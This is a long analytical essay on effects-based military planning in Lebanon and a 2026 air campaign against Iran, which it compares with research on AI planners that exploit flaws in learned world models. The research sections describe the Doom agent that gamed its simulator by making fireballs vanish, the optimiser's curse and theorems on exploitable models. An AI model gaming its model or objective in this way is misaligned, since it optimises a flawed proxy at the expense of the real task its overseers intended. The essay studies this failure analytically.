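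But Israel could have abandoned its original model sooner. Its intelligence service had given an accurate forecast by the third day. On 26 July, Major General Ido Nehushtan told Halutz that only a major ground operation could remove the Katyusha threat, and that if the government would not approve one, the IDF should advise it to stop the campaign. Halutz continued with air strikes and small raids into August.

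## The air campaign against Iran, 2026

The Israeli air force spent the twenty years after the Lebanon war improving on its performance there. *La fureur tombée du ciel* (Noël and Tenenbaum, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes how it learned to find and strike fleeting targets in large numbers, used AI to speed up the work, and quadrupled its sortie rate. On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States jointly attacked Iran in operations named Roaring Lion and Epic Fury. Their planners had far better sensors, weapons and computers than the officers who had used EBO. The campaign is therefore evidence about whether EBO failed because it lacked data or because its causal models were wrong.

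Israel killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, in the opening strikes. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the attackers appeared to have timed the operation around American intelligence on where he would be. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The plan for the first 24 hours against Iraq in 1991 listed 152, excluding army units and missile sites.

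Boot (2026), in *The Iran War's Hard Lessons*, puts the American and Israeli total for the first month at 13,000 targets. Noël and Tenenbaum give about 24,000 for the 40 days up to the ceasefire of 8 April. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless they are counts of different things, and Noël and Tenenbaum describe theirs sometimes as targets and sometimes as strikes.

### The effects that planners wanted

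Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, set out the official aims at a briefing on 2 March (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). The United States would destroy Iran's offensive missiles, its missile production, its navy and other security infrastructure, and ensure that it never had nuclear weapons. Hegseth said this was "not a so-called regime-change war", but he also hoped that Iranians would seize the opportunity. The same day, O'Hanlon and Talmadge described overthrowing the regime as one of President Donald Trump's aspirations (*After the strike*, 2026). Noël and Tenenbaum conclude that the two allies' theory of victory was to change the regime by killing its leaders.

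American commanders did use some of the language of EBO. At a second briefing, on 4 March, General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said planners had identified "key centers of gravity" that let Iran project power abroad, and had then worked out where precise strikes would have the greatest strategic effect (Iran Watch transcript).

David Deptula, who planned the attacks on Iraq in 1991, discussed the campaign that day in the Mitchell Institute's podcast *Operation Epic Fury*. Judging from public information, he saw an effects-based approach aimed at "systemic paralysis". He added that whether it would achieve the desired political outcome was a separate question.

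The public evidence does not show whether planners worked out how these strikes would lead to the fall or submission of Iran's government, or whether they used anything like ONA. Analysts have tried to infer the planners' theory from the targets, and they disagree. Al Jazeera Centre for Studies' *Strategic Paralysis and Escalatory Spillover* treats the campaign as an application of Warden's five rings, while Noël and Tenenbaum trace it to an Israeli preference for eliminating enemies and for intelligence-led targeting. Strikes on leaders and headquarters fit both accounts. The campaign is therefore an imperfect test of EBO as a doctrine, but a good test of the belief that destroying a state's leaders and key systems will make it behave as the attacker wants.

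### What better targeting could improve

The main account of AI's role comes from anonymous sources who spoke to the Washington Post. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* quotes the Post as reporting that the US military had paired Maven, its system for analysing intelligence and finding targets, with Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. According to the Post, the two systems together suggested hundreds of targets, supplied precise coordinates and ranked the targets by importance, which turned weeks of battle planning into real-time operations. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded Epic Fury, said on the twelfth day that his forces were achieving lethal effects "in entirely new ways", although his command's fact sheets did not list Maven.

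Analysts can check a target's coordinates against an image, but ranking targets by importance depends on what the planner thinks will happen after each strike. If the planner wrongly believes that a headquarters controls the missile crews, a faster system will put it at the top of the target list sooner.

The power-station chain in the Hondo example gives a rough idea of what better targeting can achieve. Sensors, weapons and computers mostly improve the first four links. Even if those links never failed, the chance of the whole chain holding would rise from 19 per cent to only 30 per cent, because the two links about the commander's reasoning would be no stronger. Better intelligence about the commander might persuade the planner to try something else, but it would not make the commander more likely to keep his minelayers in port.

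The killing of Khamenei followed this pattern. The attackers knew enough about Iran's leadership to find and kill him. Mossad, Israel's intelligence agency, had penetrated Iran's security services to a degree that Noël and Tenenbaum call unprecedented. But his son Mojtaba succeeded him, and the government survived.

In *Strategic Attack on Iran*, an essay published by Just Security in early August, law professor Michael Schmitt compares the campaign with US Air Force doctrine. The doctrine, dated August 2025, advises that attacks on leaders work best against a single dominant figure whom the enemy cannot easily replace, or against a rigid hierarchy. In Iran, the supreme leader shared power with institutions such as the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Schmitt also suggests that killing Khamenei on the first night used up the attackers' greatest leverage before any bargaining and convinced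 Iran's leaders that they were fighting for survival.

### The missiles underground

Judging by early figures, the attack on Iran's missiles seemed to be working. On 4 March, Caine reported that Iran was firing 86 per cent fewer ballistic missiles than on the first day, and 73 per cent fewer attack drones. By late March, according to US Central Command, launches had fallen by more than 90 per cent. On 8 April, Hegseth declared that the campaign had left Iran's military "combat-ineffective for years to come".

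But a fall in launches, like an unmined strait, has several possible explanations. The bombing may have destroyed the launchers or trapped them underground, or Iran may have been saving its missiles.

Two newspaper reports in May suggested that much of Iran's missile force had survived. In The Washington Post on 7 May, Strobel, Hudson and Nakashima (2026) cited a US official who said Iran still had about 75 per cent of its mobile launchers and 70 per cent of its missiles, and had reopened almost all of its underground stores. The day before, Trump had said that 18 or 19 per cent of the missiles remained.

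The New York Times then described classified assessments from early May in an article that the Oman Observer carried on 13 May as *Iran retains substantial missile capabilities* (2026). According to these assessments, Iran had regained access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the Strait of Hormuz, and about 90 per cent of its underground missile facilities nationwide were at least partly working. The Times and the earlier newspaper report both relied on anonymous officials and may have drawn on some of the same intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent estimates. A White House spokeswoman replied that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "delusional" or a mouthpiece for the Revolutionary Guard.

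A rough calculation supports the newspapers' account. The Post put Iran's pre-war stock at about 2,500 ballistic missiles, so if Iran kept 70 per cent, it fired or lost about 750. Caine had said that Iran fired more than 500 in the first four days. That leaves fewer than 250 for both the next five weeks of launches and the missiles destroyed by bombing. Iran assembled some new missiles, so the total was somewhat higher, but unless the pre-war estimate was much too low, the bombing destroyed only a small part of the stockpile.

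The Times's sources blamed a shortage of bombs more than a lack of information. American planners had too few weapons that could penetrate the bunkers, and wanted to keep some for possible wars with China or North Korea. They therefore blocked many of the tunnel entrances instead of destroying what was inside, and Iran dug its way back in. The strikes may have suppressed launches for weeks, which was useful during the fighting, but officials had described this temporary effect as permanent.

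Bombers had struggled against mobile launchers long before EBO. The pseudonymous newsletter writer Secretary of Defense Rock (2026), in *Square Peg in a Round Hole*, compares the Iran campaign with the Scud hunt of 1991 and the Allied bombing of German V-weapons in the Second World War. The Allies found 96 large launch sites in France and bombed them so heavily that the Germans used no more than two. The Germans then switched to small, camouflaged sites, and further bombing had little effect on how much they fired.

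### Iran's preparations and the strait

Iran had been preparing for this kind of attack for about as long as Israel had been improving its air force. *Outgunned, But Not Outplayed* (Shuker and Milburn, 14 July 2026) describes Iran's "mosaic defense", a decentralised command structure that the Revolutionary Guard formally adopted in 2005 to survive the killing of its leaders. Like Hezbollah, Iran had reduced its dependence on the nodes it expected an enemy to strike first.

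Iran also attacked the nodes that American airpower depended on. *Iranian strikes target the infrastructure behind US airpower* (Scanlon, 2026) reported on 1 April that Iran had hit at least seven American bases. The strikes damaged five refuelling aircraft on 13 March and an E-3 radar aircraft on 27 March, along with radars and satellite terminals. Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center told Scanlon that the pattern showed that Iran understood how American airpower worked. An essay in War on the Rocks makes the same point, noting that Iran did this without challenging American aircraft in the air. These were physical systems in known places, the kind of target Mattis thought effects-based methods worked against.

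Iran's most damaging response was to close the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil normally passes. Joint Forces Command had used its Hondo example to teach officers to plan for this problem, but keeping the strait open was not among the aims Hegseth listed on 2 March. Noël and Tenenbaum write that the allies added the reopening of Hormuz later, out of economic necessity.

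American and Israeli forces sank most of Iran's navy, but Iran did not need a navy to keep ships away. The most common model of its Shahed attack drone costs about $35,000, and such drones can be built in small warehouses. Danny Citrinowicz, a former Israeli intelligence officer, told the Post that one drone hitting one ship was enough to stop insurers from covering tankers. The strait's closure therefore depended on how shipowners and insurers judged the risk, and bombing could change their judgement only by making attacks very rare.

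The Americans already had the warning they needed, so more data would not necessarily have prevented this mistake. Shuker and Milburn note that the US military had for decades identified Hormuz as the main risk of a war with Iran. They also cite two officials familiar with the early planning, who said that the administration had underestimated Iran's willingness to close the strait and that it could probably have prevented the closure by putting naval forces there from the start. According to Schmitt, military leaders anticipated the closure, but political leaders rejected the premise. As in Millennium Challenge, analysts had a better picture of the enemy than the one decision-makers acted on.

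### Success, failure and unclear aims

Noël and Tenenbaum judged the results about a month after the ceasefire. The table lists their verdict on each aim and what that aim required besides accurate strikes.

| Aim | Verdict in May 2026 | What else it required |
|---|---|---|
| Change the regime | Failed | Iranian officials, soldiers or citizens turning against the government |
| Dismantle the nuclear programme | Partial success, with 440 kg of highly enriched uranium still unresolved | Access to hidden or buried material |
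| Dismantle the ballistic missile force | Partial success | Enough bunker-penetrating bombs, and no chance for Iran to dig out |
| Destroy the navy | Largely achieved | Very little |
| Break up Iran's network of allied armed groups | Failed | The groups losing the means or the will to fight |
| Reopen the Strait of Hormuz | Not achieved | Shipowners and insurers believing it was safe |

Officials who call the campaign a success can point to the damage to Iran's navy, its shattered air defences and its dead commanders. Some outside analysts also defend the result. *Strategic Attack on Iran* (Small Wars Journal, 7 August 2026), a review of the debate, summarises Lance Gordon's argument that the strikes contained Iran without changing its regime, much as the United States contained Iraq after 1991. Containment is a reasonable standard, but Iran's continuing hold over shipping is evidence that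 the campaign has not achieved it.

Schmitt concluded in August that airpower had proved "both essential and insufficient". It had let the United States strike almost anywhere in Iran, but had given it no control over how Iran responded. He also thought that American targeting had drifted from seeking particular effects towards wearing down Iran's forces in general. On this view, the military had a sound doctrine, under which planners should expect an enemy that thinks and adapts, but did not follow it in the campaign.

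Other critics blame the war's aims, as Henriksen did for Lebanon. *Three independent justifications for the U.S./Israeli operations against Iran* (2026) quotes a podcast of 6 March in which Ed Carr of the Economist counted five American reasons for the war. In *Clausewitz on Operation Epic Fury*, an essay of 21 July, Schmitt (2026) judged the strategic design deficient from the start. Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, said in March that "targetry never makes up for a lack of strategy".

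Unclear aims help explain why nobody had prepared a way to turn Khamenei's death into a new government, but they explain less about Hormuz. Once the allies had decided to reopen the strait, they had a clear aim, measurable by counting ships, and months of air supremacy still did not achieve it. Breaking Defense's July opinion article *Iran was the most successful failure in US airpower history* (2026) blames the plan itself, which was detailed about destruction but had no serious answer to Iran's strategy of disruption. This explains the failure in the strait more convincingly, although clearer aims at the start might have put warships there in time.

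The April ceasefire did not end the war. The two governments signed a memorandum in June. But on 11 July, American forces struck Iran again after an attack on a civilian ship, and Iran declared the strait closed once more (Associated Press, *US military says it is striking Iran in response to attack*, 2026). Trump announced another round of strikes on 2 August. By 20 November, Schmitt thought the United States had won nearly every engagement but was losing the war (*The Iran War*, 2026).

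Trump disagrees, and in a 3 December post quoted in CBS News's *Iran claims more tankers hitting sea mines in Strait of Hormuz*, he praised the American blockade of Iran's ports and said the United States was winning "without even using major force". The next day, Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable, while more tankers came under attack, according to CBS News's *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Central Command said it had guided more than 4,000 commercial ships out in recent months and had just destroyed a mine-laying sea drone, the second in a week. Many ships can now get through under American protection, but the strait was already open to them before the war.

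## AI agents that plan inside learned simulators

In Lebanon and Iran, the attackers' models failed largely because the enemy had spent years preparing to make them wrong. An AI planner can fail without an enemy when its search picks out plans whose scores in the model are too high, which is called model exploitation. Researchers can study this failure far more closely than historians can a failed air campaign, because they can run the same policy in the model and in the real environment and compare the scores.

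### An agent trained in a copy of Doom

An early and influential example is Ha and Schmidhuber's experiment with the video game Doom, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (2018). In their version of the game, monsters on the far side of a room throw fireballs, and the player can only move left, move right or stand still. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100. An agent solves the game if it averages more than 750 across 100 attempts.

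The agent had three parts. One neural network compressed each picture of the room into 64 numbers. A second network, the world model, predicted the next 64 numbers and whether the player would die. It had learned from recordings of 10,000 games played with random moves. The third part, the controller, chose the moves. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the world model, so it first played the real game when they tested it. They used an evolutionary search, which tried 64 controllers at a time and based the next 64 on the most successful.

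The world model gave probabilities for several possible next pictures. A setting called the temperature controlled how often the simulator chose an unlikely one. Ha and Schmidhuber trained agents at five temperatures, with these average scores and standard deviations:

| Temperature | Score in the simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 ± 140 | 193 ± 58 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 ± 277 | 196 ± 50 |
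| 1.00 | 1,145 ± 690 | 868 ± 511 |
| 1.15 | 918 ± 546 | 1,092 ± 556 |
| 1.30 | 732 ± 269 | 753 ± 139 |
| Random moves | Not applicable | 210 ± 108 |

At the lowest temperature, the agent was almost perfect in the simulator and no better than random in the real game. Raising the temperature made the simulator more random, which narrowed the gap between the two scores and then reversed it. At a temperature of 1.15, the simulated fireballs flew so erratically that the real game was easier than training, and the agent beat the previous best reported score of 820. At 1.30, the simulator was so hard that the agent learned less, and it only just passed the 750 mark.

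The simulated scores fall steadily as the temperature rises, so they can't be used to identify 1.15 as the best setting. That requires tests in the real game, and a staff preparing for a war has no equivalent of those tests.

### Two faults in the simulator

In their first experiments, Ha and Schmidhuber noticed that the agent had learned to move in a way that kept the simulated monsters from firing and made any fireball that started to form disappear. These movements do not work in the real game. The world model was only an approximation, trained only on random play, and it could not keep track of how many monsters were in the room. The controller could also read the world model's internal memory, which Ha and Schmidhuber compared to letting a player see inside the game engine, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a state without fireballs.

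A different fault explains the score of 2,086. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulator nearly always chose the most likely next picture, and the monsters never fired, whatever the agent did. Suppose, for illustration, that a monster has a 5 per cent chance of firing at each step. Not firing is then the most likely event at every step, so a simulator that always picks the most likely event will never produce a fireball. In the real game, that monster would have about a 95 per cent chance of firing at least once in 60 steps. Davis had warned military analysts about a similar mistake when he asked them to report the best and worst outcomes as well as the most likely one.

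*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the Doom agent in a collection of 26 cases in which AI systems found unexpected solutions, and describes it as playing the model instead of the game. This description fits the agent that made fireballs disappear, because its search had found an error and used it. The description is less accurate for the agent that scored 2,086, which had nothing to find because any way of moving would have kept it alive. The experiment's most quoted pair of numbers is therefore better evidence of a bad simulator than of model exploitation.

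The same kind of world model worked well when the agent trained in the real environment. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for a car-racing game in the game itself, using the world model only to predict what was likely to happen next. The agent scored 906 on average, enough to solve the task, compared with 632 for a similar controller without those predictions.

### The optimiser's curse

A planner can overestimate the plan it chooses even when its estimates are right on average. Suppose a staff is comparing plans to keep the Straits of Hondo free of mines, and every plan would keep them clear for 30 days. The errors in the staff's estimates are independent and follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation (σ) of five days. If the staff chooses the plan with the highest estimate out of ten, that estimate will on average be about 1.5σ too high, so the commander will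 expect nearly 38 days instead of 30. If it chooses from 1,000 plans, the estimate will on average be about 3.2σ too high, and the commander will expect 46 days.

Even if each of the staff's estimates is unbiased, picking the plan with the highest one favours estimates with large positive errors. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimiser's curse in 2006. The expected overestimate grows with the number of plans, quickly at first and then slowly. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig that puts it at about 0.85σ for three plans and 2σ for 30, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors. For a million plans, it is about 4.9σ.

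The optimizer's curse is weaker when the plans differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) gives figures for three alternatives. If each is better than the next by one σ, the planner picks the best one 73 per cent of the time and overrates its choice by 0.54σ on average. If the gaps are three σ, these figures are 98 per cent and 0.07σ. The original paper gave 0.22σ instead of 0.54σ because of a mistake in its simulation.

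When all the plans are equally good, the curse leaves the commander disappointed but no worse off. It does more harm when the staff can estimate some plans more accurately than others. Suppose one plan relies on guarding the enemy's ports, and the staff knows it will keep the strait clear for 35 days. Nine others rely on guesses about the enemy commander. Each would actually keep the strait clear for 30 days, but the staff's estimates for them have a standard deviation of eight days. The highest of those nine estimates will average about 42 days, and at least one will exceed 35 about 94 per cent of the time. The staff will usually choose a worse plan because it knows less about it. It could correct for this by trusting uncertain estimates less, but only if it knew which estimates were uncertain.

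These calculations assume that each plan's error is independent of the others, which is rarely true inside a world model. If the model underestimates the enemy's fuel stocks, every plan that depends on the fuel running out will score too high. An error that raises every plan's score equally doesn't change the ranking, but when an error favours some plans, a search can keep raising the predicted score through small changes that rely on the error more heavily. An evolutionary search like the one in the Doom experiment builds on its best candidates, so it can reach a large error that a random sample of plans would probably have missed.

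### When the model reverses a ranking

In May 2026, Bhamidipaty and colleagues published *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, which defines exploitation by the order in which a model ranks policies. Let J(π) stand for the total reward that a policy π earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) but J_model(π′) > J_model(π).

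The size of the prediction error does not matter here. If a model overrates every Hondo plan by 20 days, the staff will still choose the right plan because the ranking stays the same, but a model that is off by only a day or two can lead them to the wrong one. The definition also excludes the extreme case in the Doom experiment where no simulated monster ever fires. The simulator then gives every policy the same score, so there is no ranking for the real game to reverse.

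The paper's main theorem applies to any set of policies that includes one the planner can adjust slightly in every possible way without leaving the set. One such adjustment would be raising the chance of striking a port in a given situation from 50 to 51 per cent. On these sets, a model that does not score all policies equally must either rank them exactly as the real environment does or be open to exploitation because it reverses the order of at least one pair.

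The proof treats a policy as a list of adjustable probabilities. At any policy, one direction of adjustment raises the real value fastest, and one raises the model's predicted value fastest. If the two directions differ, some adjustment always raises the predicted value while lowering the real one. A small adjustment in that direction and a small one in the opposite direction give two policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Similarly, if a walker's map shows the ground rising to the north but it really rises to the north-east, a walker who heads west-north-west climbs on the map and descends on the ground.

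The remaining possibility is that the two directions agree at every policy in some small region. The value of a policy is a ratio of two polynomials in its probabilities, so its behaviour in one small region determines its behaviour everywhere. Bhamidipaty and colleagues use this to prove that the model and the real environment must then rank all policies identically. They also prove that restricting a planner to policies that are close to the best, or to policies that almost always take the same action in the same situation, does not rule out reversals.

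Choosing from a short, fixed list of plans may avoid this problem. A staff that compares three plans, for example, may have a crude model that happens to rank all three correctly. But the paper leaves open what conditions would guarantee a safe and useful model for such a list. Earlier researchers had found such a condition for reward hacking, a related failure in which the objective is wrong. A planner that values only the immediate reward also avoids the problem, because it does not use predictions about what happens next.

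The theorem guarantees only that a reversed pair exists. The two policies may be almost equally good, or the search may never compare them.

### How far ahead a planner can safely look

To separate harmful reversals from trivial ones, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if one policy scores more than ε higher than another in the model but more than ε lower in the real environment. The paper then works out how far ahead a planner can look before a reversal of that size becomes possible.

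The calculation needs two other quantities. One is the model's worst-case error, δ, which is the most by which it can misjudge the probability of any set of outcomes of a single action, in any situation. The other is the effective horizon, which describes how much a planner cares about the future. If a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay, the effective horizon is ten steps. For rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the longest horizon that rules out such reversals is

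H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If the designer tolerates a reversal worth one step's full reward (ε = 1), the formula simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ. A worst-case error of 0.01 then allows 11 steps, and an error of 0.0001 allows 101. Planning about ten times as far ahead therefore requires a model about a hundred times as accurate.

The paper proves that a more generous formula is impossible, using an example like this one. A ferry earns 1 for each day it stays afloat and can take either of two channels. One is safe, and the other carries a 1 per cent chance each day of hitting a mine and sinking permanently. The model swaps the two channels, so its prediction for any single day is wrong by only one percentage point, but planning with it leads the ferry into the mined channel. With an effective horizon of 11 days, the safe channel is worth 11 and the mined channel 10. With a horizon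 of 101 days, the safe channel is worth 101 and the mined channel only 50.5.

The hundredfold figure assumes that the tolerance stays at 1 while the total reward at stake grows from 11 to 101. A designer might instead tolerate a reversal worth a tenth of the total. The same mathematics then gives a horizon of 1 + 1/(9δ), which is about 12 steps for an error of 0.01 and 112 for an error of 0.001. Under this looser standard, planning ten times as far ahead requires a model that is only about ten times as accurate.

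The proofs of the guarantee cover environments with a finite number of situations and actions, while a robot's joints can take a continuous range of positions. The basic definition is binary, so it treats a reversal that does almost no harm the same as one that sinks the ferry. A planner also cannot look up δ, because δ depends on the model's largest error across all situations, including those for which nobody has data. A low average error on test data does not limit that largest error.

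The formula is also a poor predictor of how large reversals will be. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares it with the largest reversals in some very small examples, each with three situations and an effective horizon of ten steps. In one, δ was 0.81 and the formula allowed for a reversal of 8.79, but the largest was worth 0.66. In another, δ was 0.64 and the formula allowed for 8.52, but the largest was worth 4.35. The model with the smaller worst-case error was more dangerous because its errors affected the comparison between policies more.

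### Experiments in 2026

Spieler and Behnke (2026), in *Dream-MPC*, looked for exploitation and found little. Their planner takes a few action sequences from a trained policy and adjusts each in the direction that raises its predicted reward. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. They tested it on a task where a simulated two-part pendulum must swing itself upright, with three training runs and ten test episodes for each. The model's predicted rewards were close to those the agent received. They suggest that the planning horizon was short enough to avoid large errors, and that frequent replanning also helped.

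Two other features of the system probably contributed. It searched only five candidate sequences, with one round of adjustment, whereas an older planner in the same comparison used 1,000 candidates and ten rounds. It also kept collecting new experience in the real environment and retraining the model on it. The training data for the Doom agent's world model, by contrast, included no play by a trained agent.

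This is encouraging but narrow evidence. The pendulum moves chaotically, so its rewards are hard to predict well. But agents of this kind averaged only 147 out of a possible 1,000 on the task, and correctly predicting a poor result is a weak test of whether optimisation leads a model to overestimate rewards. An accurate prediction for the chosen policy also does not prove that the model ranked the policies correctly, since it may have underrated a better one.

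Some of Spieler and Behnke's other results fit the theory better. On some tasks, lengthening the horizon or adding rounds of adjustment made the agent perform worse, which they thought might be due to errors in the model. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, an established planning system called TD-MPC2 overestimated future rewards early in training and underestimated them by the end. Even so, planning in an imperfect model that is exploitable in principle can still improve an agent's decisions. Across 24 simulated control tasks, replacing the planner in another recent system with theirs raised the average score by 20.5 per cent.

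Models trained on little data have more obvious faults. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, July 2026) trained world models of simple mazes on 500 recorded moves each. In ten-by-ten mazes, the models predicted 87.6 per cent of moves correctly. The paper illustrates the danger with an agent that reaches its goal in three steps instead of seven by passing through a wall.

The average accuracy understates this danger because a planner favours routes that the model wrongly shows as short. If the model leaves out a wall, some routes look shorter than they are, and a search for the shortest route will tend to select them. An added wall only makes the planner take a longer route. Feedback on the models' imagined moves raised their accuracy to 97.2 per cent, but this figure measures prediction, not how well an agent would then find its way. The improvement does not change the result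 of the safe-horizon formula, because each move in a maze has one certain result and a single confident mistake therefore makes δ equal to 1. With a tolerance of 1, the guarantee covers only two steps.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues also describe a real robotaxi that failed to model a pedestrian trapped underneath it and drove on, dragging the person along. The modelling error was serious, but they do not suggest that the car's planner had found a plan that exploited it. Limiting a planner's search may help prevent failures of that kind, but it does nothing when the car has no representation of a person trapped underneath it.

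### Second- and third-order effects

EBO's advocates hoped to predict effects several steps down a causal chain. In the power-station example, the silent radar is a second-order effect, and the commander losing track of the opposing fleet is a third-order one. The safe horizon helps to explain why the model must be much more accurate for each further step. The confident planner put the chance that the commander would reach the intended conclusion at 0.9. If the true chance was 0.5, the model's worst-case error was at least 0.4. For a tolerance of 1, that gives a safe horizon of at most about 2.6 steps, and the commander's decision is the sixth link in the chain.

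This is a loose use of the formula, which assumes a reward is available at every step. A plan can also succeed beyond the safe horizon. But the horizon depends on the model's worst error, which here is in how it represents psychology, so more data on the power grid would not lengthen it.

It is harder to show that model exploitation, in the strict sense, contributed to EBO's failures. A complete ONA database could have encouraged it. With 100 key nodes, there are 161,700 combinations of three, and a planner who scored them all would probably have picked one that relied on an analyst's mistake. But in 2002 Kernan said that the analytical tools ONA needed did not yet exist, and there is no public evidence that staffs in the earlier campaigns scored thousands of plans in a causal model and chose the highest-scoring one. Their models were usually wrong before anyone searched them. Halutz's plan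 in 2006 depended on pressure from the Lebanese government that, according to Naveh, nobody really believed in. EBO's failures are therefore closer to the Doom simulator in which monsters never fired than to the agent that learned to make fireballs disappear.

The optimiser's curse is more likely to have affected the target lists that AI systems reportedly produced for the Iran campaign. If software ranks hundreds of targets by importance, it will tend to have overestimated the importance of those at the top, even if its estimates are right on average. Nobody has published the data that would show whether this happened.

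Human planners also know things that are not in their model. An officer would reject a plan that relied on making missiles vanish by walking in a certain pattern, but the Doom controller had no other knowledge to check the simulator against. AI agents are easier to test, however. Ha and Schmidhuber could run an agent through 100 real games and see at once that it had failed, while NATO's planners had one war over Kosovo and could not establish why Milosevic gave in.

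The comparison also leaves out adaptation. Doom's monsters follow the same rules in every game, and the theorems in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compare a model with a fixed real environment. The paper mentions the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that a policy based on people's past behaviour can fail because they change their behaviour in response to it, but its proofs do not cover that case. Once Red adapts to the first strike, a safe horizon based on the model's old accuracy no longer holds.

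## Opponents that respond to the plan

A model of an opponent can be accurate until someone acts on it, unlike the Doom simulator, which was wrong before any agent trained in it. A correct record of the roads an enemy uses becomes wrong once bombers target those roads and the enemy switches to others. In a real war, it can be hard to tell whether a model was always wrong or became wrong because someone acted on it. Hezbollah, for example, had reorganised itself years before Israel's planners acted on their model of it.

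### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using large statistical models of national economies to compare policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), argued that these comparisons were invalid however well the models fitted the past. His objection was that the economy's true structure changes when policy changes, which is a separate problem from estimating that structure badly.

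The standard approach predicted the economy's next state from its current state, the government's actions and a set of fixed parameters, θ. But θ summarises the decisions of households and firms, which depend on what they expect the government to do. Lucas therefore wrote the parameters as θ(λ), to show that they change when the government changes its policy rule, λ.

One of his examples is the apparent trade-off between inflation and output. A seller who sees the price of his goods rise cannot tell whether demand for them has grown or all prices are rising, so he produces a little more in either case. Suppose, using invented figures, that people expect 2 per cent inflation, and that each point above this raises output by half a per cent. Output will then be 1 per cent higher in years with 4 per cent inflation than in years with 2 per cent. If a government tries to exploit this by keeping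 inflation at 4 per cent, it will get the extra output only until people expect 4 per cent.

People's expectations can also make a policy more powerful than the models predict. Lucas considered a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Firms that expect the credit to end soon will buy early, while firms that think it is permanent have no reason to hurry. He estimated that a credit that was typically off for five years and on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect of a credit that firms thought was permanent.

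Lucas accepted that the models forecast well over a few quarters, partly because forecasters kept adjusting the parameters as they drifted. But he denied that this was evidence the models could compare policies. Similarly, an intelligence staff may forecast next week's convoys well without knowing what the enemy would do if bombers closed the road.

He concluded that governments should follow rules that people know and understand, because only then are people's responses predictable, but this advice is much harder for a general to follow.

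### When retraining settles down

An obvious response to a changing opponent is to keep updating the model. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when this is certain to succeed. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome it was meant to predict. For instance, a bank that thinks a borrower is likely to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

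In their framework, the data depend on the model in use. Retraining means fitting a new model to the data that the last one produced, then repeating the process. For a suitably smooth and curved measure of error, retraining is certain to settle on a single model if

ε < γ/β.

Here ε is the most the data can shift when the model changes by one unit, γ is the minimum curvature of the measure of error, and β limits how fast the slope of that measure can change. The ratio β/γ limits how far the best-fitting model moves when the data shift by one unit. The condition therefore requires each round of retraining to change the model by less than the round before.

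Suppose a staff forecasts the number of convoys that will use a road next month and sends bombers in proportion. The enemy sends 90 convoys if the staff forecasts none, and half a convoy fewer for each one forecast. If the staff first forecasts 90 and then always uses the latest count, its forecasts will be 90, 45, 67.5, 56.25 and so on, converging to 60. Here ε is 0.5 and, with squared error, γ/β is 1, so the condition holds. If the enemy instead holds back a whole convoy for each one forecast, ε is 1 and the forecasts alternate between 90 and 0 forever.

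Retraining may still settle in some cases that break the condition, but Perdomo and colleagues prove that it can fail to settle if any one of their assumptions does not hold. A stable model predicts well in the conditions it has helped to create, but another model might have produced conditions that were easier to predict. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that the best model, judged after people have reacted to it, has an error no greater than that of any stable model. Neither stability nor low error measures whether the staff is winning the war, and in the convoy example 60 convoys still get through even though the forecast of 60 is accurate.

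One advantage of the framework is that the planner does not need to know why people react. *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), a survey, points out that it relies on assumptions about how smoothly people's behaviour changes, whereas related approaches model what people want. But the framework also assumes that people react to the same model in the same way whenever it is used. That fits what Davis called programmed adaptation but not creative adaptation, because an enemy that improvises may respond in a new way to a plan it has seen before.

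### An inspector and a smuggler

In this example, which uses invented figures, an opponent reacts too abruptly for retraining to work. A smuggler sends one shipment a day by road A or road B, and an inspector can watch only one road. If the inspector picks the right road, he catches the shipment 90 per cent of the time on A and 60 per cent on B. In the past, the smuggler has used A 80 per cent of the time.

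Based on that record, always inspecting A should catch 72 per cent of shipments (0.8 × 0.9), and always inspecting B only 12 per cent. So the inspector chooses A, and catches nothing once the smuggler notices and moves to B. If the inspector retrains on the new data, he moves to B, and the smuggler goes back to A. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with the same pattern, in which retraining makes the forecast alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

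The inspector can do better by choosing at random. If he inspects A with probability p and B otherwise, he catches 0.9p of the shipments on A and 0.6(1 − p) of those on B. Both are 36 per cent when p is 0.4, so he then catches 36 per cent on average whichever road the smuggler uses. His inspections are more effective on A, so he needs fewer there than on B to make the roads equally risky.

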